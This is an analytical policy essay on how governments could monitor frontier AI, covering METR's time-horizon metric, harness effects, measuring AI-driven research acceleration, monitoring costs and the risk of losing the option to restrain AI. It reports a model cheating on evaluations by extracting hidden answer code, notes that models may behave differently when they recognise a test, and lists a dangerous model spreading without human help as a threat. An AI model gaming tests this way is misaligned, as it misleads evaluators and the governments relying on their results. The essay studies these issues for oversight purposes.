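The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined it as the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter.

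METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and records how long they take. It runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance is one half. This chance is an average over tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

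The measure gave governments and forecasters a single trend to follow. According to METR figures collected in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-3.5 managed tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes, OpenAI's o1 about 40 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours.

To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. If the model completes nearly everything, a very large h fits the results about as well as a moderate one. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger set helped only briefly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. After correcting an error in its method in March, METR estimated the model's h at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement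 "extremely noisy."

In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

The June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added a different problem. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

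| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A government whose rule applied at 40 hours, for example, could not have told from METR's test whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached that threshold.

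In November METR published a new version with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. METR had fixed the measurement, but it had no firm reading of the best models from May to November. At that rate of doubling, their horizon would have more than tripled in those six months. A government that relied on the chart would have been least informed when capabilities were changing quickly.

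The human times are another source of error. In March 2026 METR estimated that correcting for noise in them might cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0 to 60%. The people METR times also know less about each task than someone who does it for work, so they probably take longer.

Critics doubt that the horizon means much outside the test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people and chose them in a biased way. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models stood in 2025, and that their topics were public, so a developer could train for them, even unintentionally. One reply was that the case for exponential progress also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other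 sets of tasks. That is a better defense of the trend's direction than of any single reading, which is what a trigger would depend on.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He found that the models could handle only much shorter tasks there, and that the gap between the actual task lengths and the forecasts was growing. METR accepts part of the criticism. In a January 2026 note, it reported that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Models also do worse on the tasks in METR's new set that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

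The horizon is therefore better evidence about software and cybersecurity, where the tasks come from, than about AI's effect on the wider economy.

### One model, two scores

A test measures a model together with its harness, and changing the harness can affect the score as much as changing the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

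Both scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. The standard harness is the fair way to compare GPT-6 Astra with its competitors. A government that wants to know what harm the model could do should look at the higher score, because OpenAI's customers can build a good harness too. A test office with a basic harness will tend to underestimate models. A model can also become more capable after passing a test, without further training, if someone writes better software around it.

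A rule that refers to a test score has to specify the harness, the computing budget and how to treat cheating. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

### How much of AI research does AI do?

The automation of AI research is more closely connected to timelines than anything else a government could monitor. People have tried to measure it in at least four ways.

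One approach is to measure how much AI research is done by AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic decided what counts as leading and used its own models to make the ratings.

A government can also ask a company's staff. Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to the Indian Express. Yet METR found that the company was progressing only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true, since someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. A staff survey is therefore a poor guide to the speed of research. In May 2026 METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on one in a risk report. The sample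 was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how badly people judge such things.

Another method compares costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is the cheaper choice. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and got results between $0 and $3,300 for six AI models. The figures are rough because METR estimated the human cost partly from interviews with two contributors. They also come from a single project that people had already optimised heavily.

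The last method looks at results. If AI is speeding up research, a company's models should improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that led forecasters to shorten their timelines in November, relied partly on this method. After examining internal data for 11 weeks, METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

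A monitoring office without access to unreleased models could easily have missed the change. IFP noted that, as of August 2026, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The internal models that METR saw made that argument much harder to defend.

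Access didn't make the answer quick or precise, however. The faster trend began around October 2025, and METR reported it 13 months later. Some delay is unavoidable, because it takes several models to establish that a trend has become steeper. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached a threshold it had set for itself, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November report as meaning that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. METR's range for the true speed-up extends well above and below it, so the measurement can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it.

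The public also has to take much of the report on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on that evidence. A government with a legal right to the data would not face that limit, and Mowshowitz relays a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

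### Warning time against accuracy

The measures that give the most warning reveal the least about danger, so a government would do best to use the different measures in sequence. It can use records of chips and data centres to decide which companies to ask about training runs, notice of a run to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide where to look for incidents. Each step narrows the search for the next, more expensive one. But a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold is never tested.

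Nobody has established how often any of these measures would catch a real danger, so a government can't yet check them against a break-even point like the 60% in the worked example. The warning times below are rough and assume that developers cooperate.

| Measure | Warning time | Main error | Decision it could support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales and data centres | A year or more before a model exists | Can't distinguish training from serving customers | Which companies should report, and how many testers to hire |
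| Notice of a training run | Months before the model is ready | Misses capable models that needed less compute | Which models to test, and when |
| Capability tests | Weeks before release at best, and none if internal use causes the harm | Result depends on the harness, and tasks become too easy | Whether to delay or restrict a model, or require better security |
| Incident reports | None for the first incident, but possibly some before a larger one | Companies and users fail to report | Whether to order a fix or enforce existing law |
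| Automation of AI research | Possibly months before much more capable models, but the trend takes about a year to confirm | Developers hold the data, and estimates are wide | Whether to bring forward rules that would otherwise wait |

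## What does monitoring cost, and what harm could it do?

The US government spends at most $10 million a year on CAISI, its main office for testing frontier models. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that the budget had not changed in three years. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's wording for 2026, which gives CAISI "up to" that sum. CAISI's parent agency, the standards body NIST, received $1.85 billion.

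### What governments pay

People who want more monitoring think CAISI needs eight to ten times as much funding. IFP asks for at least $84 million a year, based on a staff of 184, and notes that the America First Policy Institute has proposed $50 to $100 million. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A narrower bill, which a House committee approved unanimously that month, would authorise $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because it was too early to know what CAISI would need. If either bill passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money separately.

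The UK already spends about that much. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is nearly nine times CAISI's budget. Published comparisons differ slightly. Winter and Bullock wrote "roughly ten times", and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Star also mentions £360 million of government backing for UK AISI, but that would last more than five years at £66 million a year, so it shouldn't be compared with CAISI's annual figure.

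UK AISI's budget also leaves out some of the resources it uses, such as its priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

Tracking compute is harder to price. In the United States, the work would probably fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls chip exports. The bureau received $235 million for 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and a Senate bill for 2027 would raise that to $414 million. But those budgets cover all of the bureau's work, and tracking AI chips would be only part of it.

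Whether $100 million a year is "low" depends on the decision it informs. In the worked example, the test was worth 1.8 when the rule cost 10, or 18% of the cost of the rule. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on monitoring over ten years and uses it for one decision of that kind. The monitoring pays for itself if the rule in question would cost society at least $5.6 billion. If press reports and voluntary disclosures would already catch 65% of dangers, the figure doubles to about $11 billion. A licensing scheme that held back every frontier model for months could plausibly cost that much, but a duty to publish safety plans almost certainly wouldn't. So the spending is easy to justify as preparation for a major decision and hard to justify as preparation for a minor one. (The result depends on the example's invented probabilities.)

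More money may not buy proportionately more testing, though. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere. Winter and Bullock note that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude.

### What companies pay

The Commerce Department estimated companies' costs for the reporting rule it proposed in 2024 and later dropped. The text in the Federal Register (2024) sets out a procedure with several steps:

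1. Each quarter, a company emails the department if it plans, within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or the purchase of a very large computing cluster.
2. The department sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer. They cover its training plans, its security, who holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests.
3. The company has 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one.

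Winter and Bullock describe the burden as one email every few months from about five companies, but that covers only the first step. The department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year in total, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. If the total stayed the same with only five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours, about half a working year.

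The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), said that even 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which surveyed its members, also thought the estimate was too low because a single report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model development, safety testing, sales forecasting and legal teams. Neither group gave its own estimate.

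If the true total were ten times the official estimate, or 50,000 hours, it would cost the whole industry $10 million a year at an assumed $200 an hour. That is still small for companies that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Winter and Bullock therefore understate the work but are right that the burden is light.

Another complaint, made by Omaar (2024) in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, was that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects and miss strong models that needed less compute. The risk of missing strong models is real, because the compute needed for a given capability is falling. The burden on open-source projects was small in 2024, because all or nearly all existing models fell below the threshold, but it would grow as training runs got larger unless the department raised the threshold.

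### Five criteria for acting early

A cheap programme can still do harm. IFP proposes five criteria for measures that governments should adopt while the risks of automated AI research remain uncertain. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be unlikely
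- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused

The third criterion is close to what "low-regret" means. The others cover harms that don't appear in a budget.

A measure's rating depends on its design. The ratings below are for compulsory, confidential reports like those in the 2024 proposal; voluntary tests by CAISI; compulsory audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans; and a register of advanced chips and large data centres.

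| Criterion | Reporting | Testing | Audits | Compute tracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets serious harm | Mostly passes | Passes | Passes | Doubtful |
| Doesn't slow existing AI | Passes | Passes | Passes | Mostly passes |
| Cheap or useful anyway | Passes | Passes | Doubtful | Passes |
| Fair to the cautious | Passes | Doubtful | Passes | Doubtful |
| Hard to misuse | Mostly passes | Mostly passes | Doubtful | Doubtful |

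Reporting does best. It uses model size as a stand-in for danger, so it covers some large but harmless models, but it applies equally to careful and careless companies.

Voluntary testing puts participating companies at a disadvantage, because a company that submits its model risks an embarrassing result that a competitor can avoid by not submitting one. Voluntary disclosure about automated research, which IFP prefers, has the same problem, since a company that published alarming figures would attract scrutiny that a silent competitor would escape.

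Winter and Bullock concede that audits burden companies more than reports do, but they expect the burden to be fairly small if auditors protect trade secrets. They don't estimate what an audit would cost. A rule that made companies wait for an audit before each release would fail the second criterion and no longer be monitoring. Audits can also be misused, because whoever approves the auditors gains some power over the companies.

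Compute tracking raises the most doubts. A register would cover a lot of ordinary business as well as AI training, and it would burden only the countries that kept one. But it would be useful even if transformative AI never came, because it would help enforce existing US export controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that a lack of money at the bureau that enforces those controls has contributed to chip smuggling into China. The greater worry is that a government could misuse the register, because knowing who owns large amounts of computing power, and where it is, would give the government much of what it would need to decide who may use it.

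### Would a stronger agency regulate too soon?

Critics of technology regulation mostly worry about what governments would do after measuring. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The resulting laws go out of date and favour established companies, which have the most influence over how legislators write them. Dickinson thinks the general law of fraud, contract and injury can usually handle new technology without special statutes.

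He draws on Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who warned in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* against policy driven by "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios". An office dedicated to testing for worst cases could well increase that fear.

Thierer's approach still allows some monitoring. As Winter and Bullock describe it, government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through "soft law", such as voluntary standards. CAISI's voluntary tests and guidelines resemble this. The approach conflicts with monitoring mainly when reports and audits are compulsory.

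Dickinson also argues that legislators can't gather the detailed, fast-changing knowledge they would need to write good rules. His argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much of the knowledge that matters is local to particular times and places. More monitoring may therefore not fully answer it. A testing office can answer a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a secure network, but it won't learn how millions of people use the model at work. This makes Dickinson's argument stronger against detailed rules for using AI than against tests for a few dangerous capabilities. His preferred alternative also needs evidence, since a court can't compensate someone for an injury unless that person can show what caused it.

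Winter and Bullock admit that regulators who are given a new tool may use it where it isn't needed. They reply that keeping agencies weak on purpose is a poor safeguard against this, and that elected politicians should oversee strong ones. They add that an unprepared government is more likely to overreact, and IFP gives the example of a ban on new data centres.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much overreach would cancel the benefits of monitoring. Suppose an eager agency raises the share of safe systems it wrongly regulates from 10% to f, while still detecting 70% of dangerous ones. The expected loss becomes 7.4 + 8f, which reaches 10, the loss from regulating without a test, when f is 0.325. For the less worried government, which put the chance of danger at 5% and would otherwise have done nothing, the loss is 1.85 + 9.5f, which reaches 5 when f is about 0.33. In both cases,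 the test is worth nothing once the government regulates about a third of safe systems. If monitoring itself adds 1 to the loss, the limit falls to 20% in the first case and about 23% in the second.

Dickinson's history of technological panics suggests that such error rates are possible. But many of those panics happened when no agency was measuring the technology. The objection works only if monitoring makes governments more likely to regulate safe systems, and his examples don't show that it does.

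### What if the secrets leak?

A monitoring office would hold information that many people would like to steal. Under the 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department would have collected each leading company's training plans, a description of how it protected its model weights, and the results of tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons. A thief who broke in could learn the weak points of all these companies at once.

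The department planned to accept the first notifications by ordinary email. CCIA asked for a more secure channel, limits on how much the department collected, and an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted secure storage and the exemption. The law behind the proposal already barred officials from publishing the information, unless the president decided that keeping it secret would harm national defence. That exception could leave a company in a dispute with the president less protected.

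Winter and Bullock answer that governments should start collecting early because they need practice at handling secrets, and an agency that begins in a crisis will handle them less securely. This argument is persuasive for small amounts of information, but less so for details of how companies guard their weights, where a single mistake could do permanent harm. The government could reduce the risk by inspecting such material at the company and keeping only its conclusions. IFP's proposal to place CAISI staff inside frontier companies would make that possible, though those staff might also grow too friendly with the companies.

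### What if the government misuses the powers?

Because of this objection, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their package. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they say the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They argue that most of their proposals don't carry this danger, because getting very good at testing models doesn't make a government much better at threatening its citizens.

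This is true of the tests, but less so of the information companies report. The 2024 proposal's stated main purpose was to prepare the defence industry, and the department wanted the reports partly to decide whether to stimulate the development of particular kinds of model. The same reports could help an official find the company with the most to lose. An agency can also pressure companies without issuing a rule. Dickinson notes that US rulemaking has become so slow that agencies often fall back on guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to challenge.

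A government could also corrupt the measurements. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had asked the office's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared officials would alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the office more attention and money.

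This weakens the case for relying on political oversight. Winter and Bullock want Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous regulators, and IFP wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Both would be useful if the White House wanted accurate findings, but a White House that didn't could use the same connection to suppress them. The problem isn't only American, since the British government announced in July that UK AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported. A duty to publish results, with exceptions only for dangerous details and trade secrets, would make interference easier to see.

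### Does monitoring suit the companies too well?

Frontier developers have supported much of this programme. Winter and Bullock note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a larger role for CAISI, and that some leading companies have asked for compulsory audits. A sceptic could conclude that the companies want the appearance of oversight without any limits on what they do. (Whether measurement also delays stricter rules is a separate question.)

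Winter and Bullock reply that much stricter measures, such as a ban on frontier development, have no realistic chance of passing soon. We would also expect companies to support monitoring if it really were cheap, so their support is weak evidence that it's a bad bargain.

The changes companies ask for are more revealing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted reports once a year instead of every quarter, and CCIA would have accepted once or twice a year. If each annual report covered only the next six months, a company could plan, start and finish a four-month training run in the other half of the year without giving any notice. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would also grow tenfold between reports. Annual reporting would save each company a few hundred hours of staff time but remove much of the warning the reports are meant to give.

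Dickinson worries that large companies welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. He cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. The 2024 proposal would mostly have avoided this problem, because it applied only to companies with vast computing power. Compulsory audits could cause the same problem if a legislature extended them to small developers.

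### Could private organisations do it better?

Dean Ball, another critic of heavy government regulation, has argued that AI governance should rely on private mechanisms "just as much, if not more than" laws. Winter and Bullock, who quote him, think he is probably right. Private bodies can hire more easily, change their methods faster and draw on the companies' own experts. They can also get close access to a developer, as METR did at Anthropic.

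The disagreement is about how large a role this leaves for government. Winter and Bullock point out that Ball's proposal, like a similar one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, includes a well-resourced public office that licenses the private regulators or can remove their licences. Such an office needs enough expertise to recognise a bad regulator. They say Ball accepts that government has a role.

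Private bodies also have no power over a company that refuses to cooperate. Developers can agree on a safety standard, but they can't force a competitor to follow it or hand over data. A company that does cooperate can still set the terms, as Anthropic did with METR's report. Private testers could take over much of the work that IFP wants CAISI to do, perhaps for less public money, but they could not replace a legal duty to report, which is also the cheapest of the four measures.

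## Does monitoring itself keep options open?

Supporters of measurement-first policy often say that monitoring preserves options, which covers two claims. One is that monitoring helps a government make a better choice later. The other is that monitoring keeps that choice available, so the government can still act on what it has learned.

In the valley example, leaving the land wild kept the government's choice open, and the next year's finding only informed that choice. Monitoring frontier AI likewise provides information but doesn't by itself keep options open, because companies can keep training and publishing stronger models while a government watches.

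Monitoring informs policy as long as some result could change the government's mind. It keeps options open in only two cases. In the first, which Winter and Bullock rely on, experts hired to monitor could later help to regulate, which would shorten the time from a warning to a rule that companies obey. In the second, monitoring produces a record without which nobody could enforce the rule.

### Records that a later rule would need

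A government can't enforce a limit on training compute if it doesn't know where the chips are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) makes this point about any plan that involves inspecting AI hardware or shutting it down. A government that already had a register of chips could send inspectors as soon as it adopted a limit, instead of first having to find chips that some owners would by then have a reason to hide.

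The register also gets harder to compile the longer a government waits, as Barnett and colleagues warn. Capability tests are easier to postpone, because a government that doesn't test this year's models can still test next year's, though it will know less about the trend.

Barnett and colleagues rated how ready the methods of locating chips were in 2025. Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors and inspecting data centres needed no new technology. Bringing the chips together in declared data centres would take significant work. There was no working prototype of a chip that securely reports its own location. It was therefore feasible to build a basic register of chips, but not a tamper-proof one.

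The records a government needs depend on the rule it may want later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce six rules for slowing frontier AI. To enforce a complete pause, the regulator must confirm that nobody is using compute to train or improve models. To enforce a rule that companies do their AI research with models that are several months old, it must know which model the researchers are using. A cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe requires someone to estimate that risk. A chip register would help with the pause, because it shows which data centres to check, but would do little for the other two.

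Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could verify it with satellite images and electricity data, so the moratorium would depend more on knowing where the factories are than on having a list of chips. Monitoring can therefore keep one kind of rule available without helping to enforce another, and a government that hasn't considered which rules it might want could easily collect the wrong records.

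### What "the option to restrain AI" means

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) explains in detail how governments could lose the ability to act. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted plans for an international halt to dangerous AI development. He considers governments to have the option to restrain AI if they could still impose sufficient restrictions after concluding that further frontier development was too risky, even if they don't want those restrictions today.

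Barnett has a particular form of restraint in mind:

- States ban training runs above a compute threshold.
- They bring all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips go only there.
- They restrict research that would weaken the threshold, such as work on training models across scattered sites.
- They check that other states are doing the same.

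People could keep using existing models. The restrictions apply mainly to training because training is much easier to control than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch even small clusters. Deleting every copy would be hard, because the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a state that had deleted them all could not prove it to a rival.

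For this reason Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" models broadly, to include models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. By that definition, governments could lose the option when a company trains a model that automates AI research, before any model has done visible harm.

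### Fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett identifies 15 ways governments could lose the option and judges how hard each would be to reverse. The table's last column, which covers only monitoring, is not from Barnett.

| Group | Pathway | Can it be reversed? | Effect of monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Governments can't track existing chips | With difficulty | Slows it |
| Hardware | Governments can't track new chips | With difficulty | Slows it |
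| Hardware | Chip owners evade monitoring devices | Yes | Slows it |
| Thresholds | Developers train across many small sites | With difficulty | Only reveals it |
| Thresholds | Training needs less and less compute | Almost impossible | Only reveals it |
| Thresholds | New methods make training compute matter less | Almost impossible | Only reveals it |
| Thresholds | Restrictions on research fail | With difficulty | None |
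| Dangerous models | Someone trains one | Almost impossible | Only reveals it |
| Dangerous models | Someone publishes or steals one | Almost impossible | Only reveals it |
| Dangerous models | One spreads and runs without human help | Almost impossible | Only reveals it |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty | Only reveals it |
| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Yes | None |
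| Politics | States refuse international inspection | Yes | Slows it |
| Politics | States won't punish violations | Yes | None |
| Politics | AI development spreads to more countries, or the US and China fight | With difficulty | None |

Monitoring affects the hardware pathways most directly, because it gives governments a register of chips they would otherwise lack. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Once chips are sold, smugglers leave no formal records, some states may refuse to take part, and armies may not admit inspectors to their data centres. Barnett adds that tracking most of the chips may not be enough. As a hypothetical example, if the world had 10 million advanced chips and governments tracked 98% of them, the remaining 200,000 could still be enough to train a frontier model.

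Monitoring might also make states less likely to refuse inspection. Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their main data centres are and what their unreleased models can do, partly to build trust. He cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

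On the other pathways, monitoring can at best show a government what is happening. A government can measure how quickly training is getting cheaper (the estimates Barnett cites run from 3 to 60 times a year), but measuring the trend doesn't slow it. A test can show that a model is dangerous, but only after the model exists. A warning before the developer publishes the weights helps only if the government can forbid publication, which is a form of regulation.

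Monitoring reveals but does not slow the five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. It does slow four others, but governments could reverse those anyway, though two of them only with difficulty. This counts against the claim that monitoring preserves options, because under option theory, permanent losses are the ones there is most reason to avoid.

The groups are connected, however. Barnett lists eight pathways, including all three hardware ones, that could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. A register that keeps a compute limit enforceable could therefore help prevent a permanent loss, but only if the government then imposes the limit.

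### No visible point of no return

Measuring first would be safer if governments could tell when the window for regulation was about to close, but Barnett doubts that they can. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. There is also no way yet to measure whether a given system could start a process of AI research that leads to a dangerous system. Governments may discover a threshold only after crossing it, so Barnett advises them to act early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

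He has five recommendations, and they go beyond monitoring:

- **Track existing chips.** Governments would look for stockpiles at home and abroad and tighten export controls. They could require new chips to prove their location in order to work, and limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead.
- **Keep chip manufacturing concentrated.** Export controls would keep the equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspection.
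- **Develop chip monitoring.** Governments would fund or require devices that can tell training from ordinary use and withstand attack by a hostile state.
- **Track capabilities.** Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles. Governments would protect whistleblowers, and could add outside audits and permanent inspectors.
- **Start diplomacy,** above all between the United States and China.

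Barnett says these measures would cost relatively little today, and none of them halts AI development. But several are restrictions that would affect, for example, a university that wants its own chips or a company that sells chip-making equipment. Most of the measures that go beyond monitoring are meant to keep a choice available.

His advice also has a weakness: none of the five measures directly prevents a company from training a dangerous model. Governments must notice the danger in time and then impose the limit, which is why he wants them to track capabilities. Yet he also says that standard tests often miss important capabilities and that nobody can easily turn a score into a clear red line. The infrastructure would make restraint possible, but governments would still need a warning that he thinks may come too late.

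### Is the option worth keeping?

Barnett's conclusions depend on his assumption that governments would restrain AI by limiting training compute and would want strong assurance that everyone was complying. He acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring of training may be of little direct use to a government that relies on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. A government that plans to regulate how banks and hospitals use AI loses little when chips spread or training gets cheaper, because it can still inspect the banks and hospitals.

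Others doubt that governments will ever need to restrain AI development. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) names Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both Turing Award winners, as researchers who have dismissed fears about AI's risks to society as overblown. If LeCun and Sutton are right, a well-informed government would never use the option to restrain it, so the option is worth nothing. Someone who gives them only a 90% chance of being right might still want to keep the option, depending on the cost.

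The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, warns that the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. He cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. By the same logic, a government that visibly prepared to halt AI development could discourage investment even if it never did so. But the implant case is weak evidence about registers, because a register doesn't threaten companies with large payments as new liability does.

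Another objection is that governments might misuse the option. Barnett and colleagues concede that the measures they describe would significantly expand governments' authority over AI. They reply that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures, if it were possible at all. That reply won't persuade someone who thinks governments are more likely to abuse this authority than to need it.

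Using the option would also have major drawbacks. Gan models a company that puts all its compute into safety research before resuming development. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so the figures only illustrate the trade-off. Gan also points out that a pause leaves people exposed to any danger from models already in use. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would catch up in about a year, so a country acting alone could use the option only briefly before it lost its lead.

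### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology while still learning about its harms. Their answers depend mainly on whether learning requires using the technology and whether society can reverse its adoption.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns just by waiting. In their model, a new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability p that the technology is disastrous. If a disastrous technology would cause a disaster at a yearly rate λ, each year without one multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(−λ).

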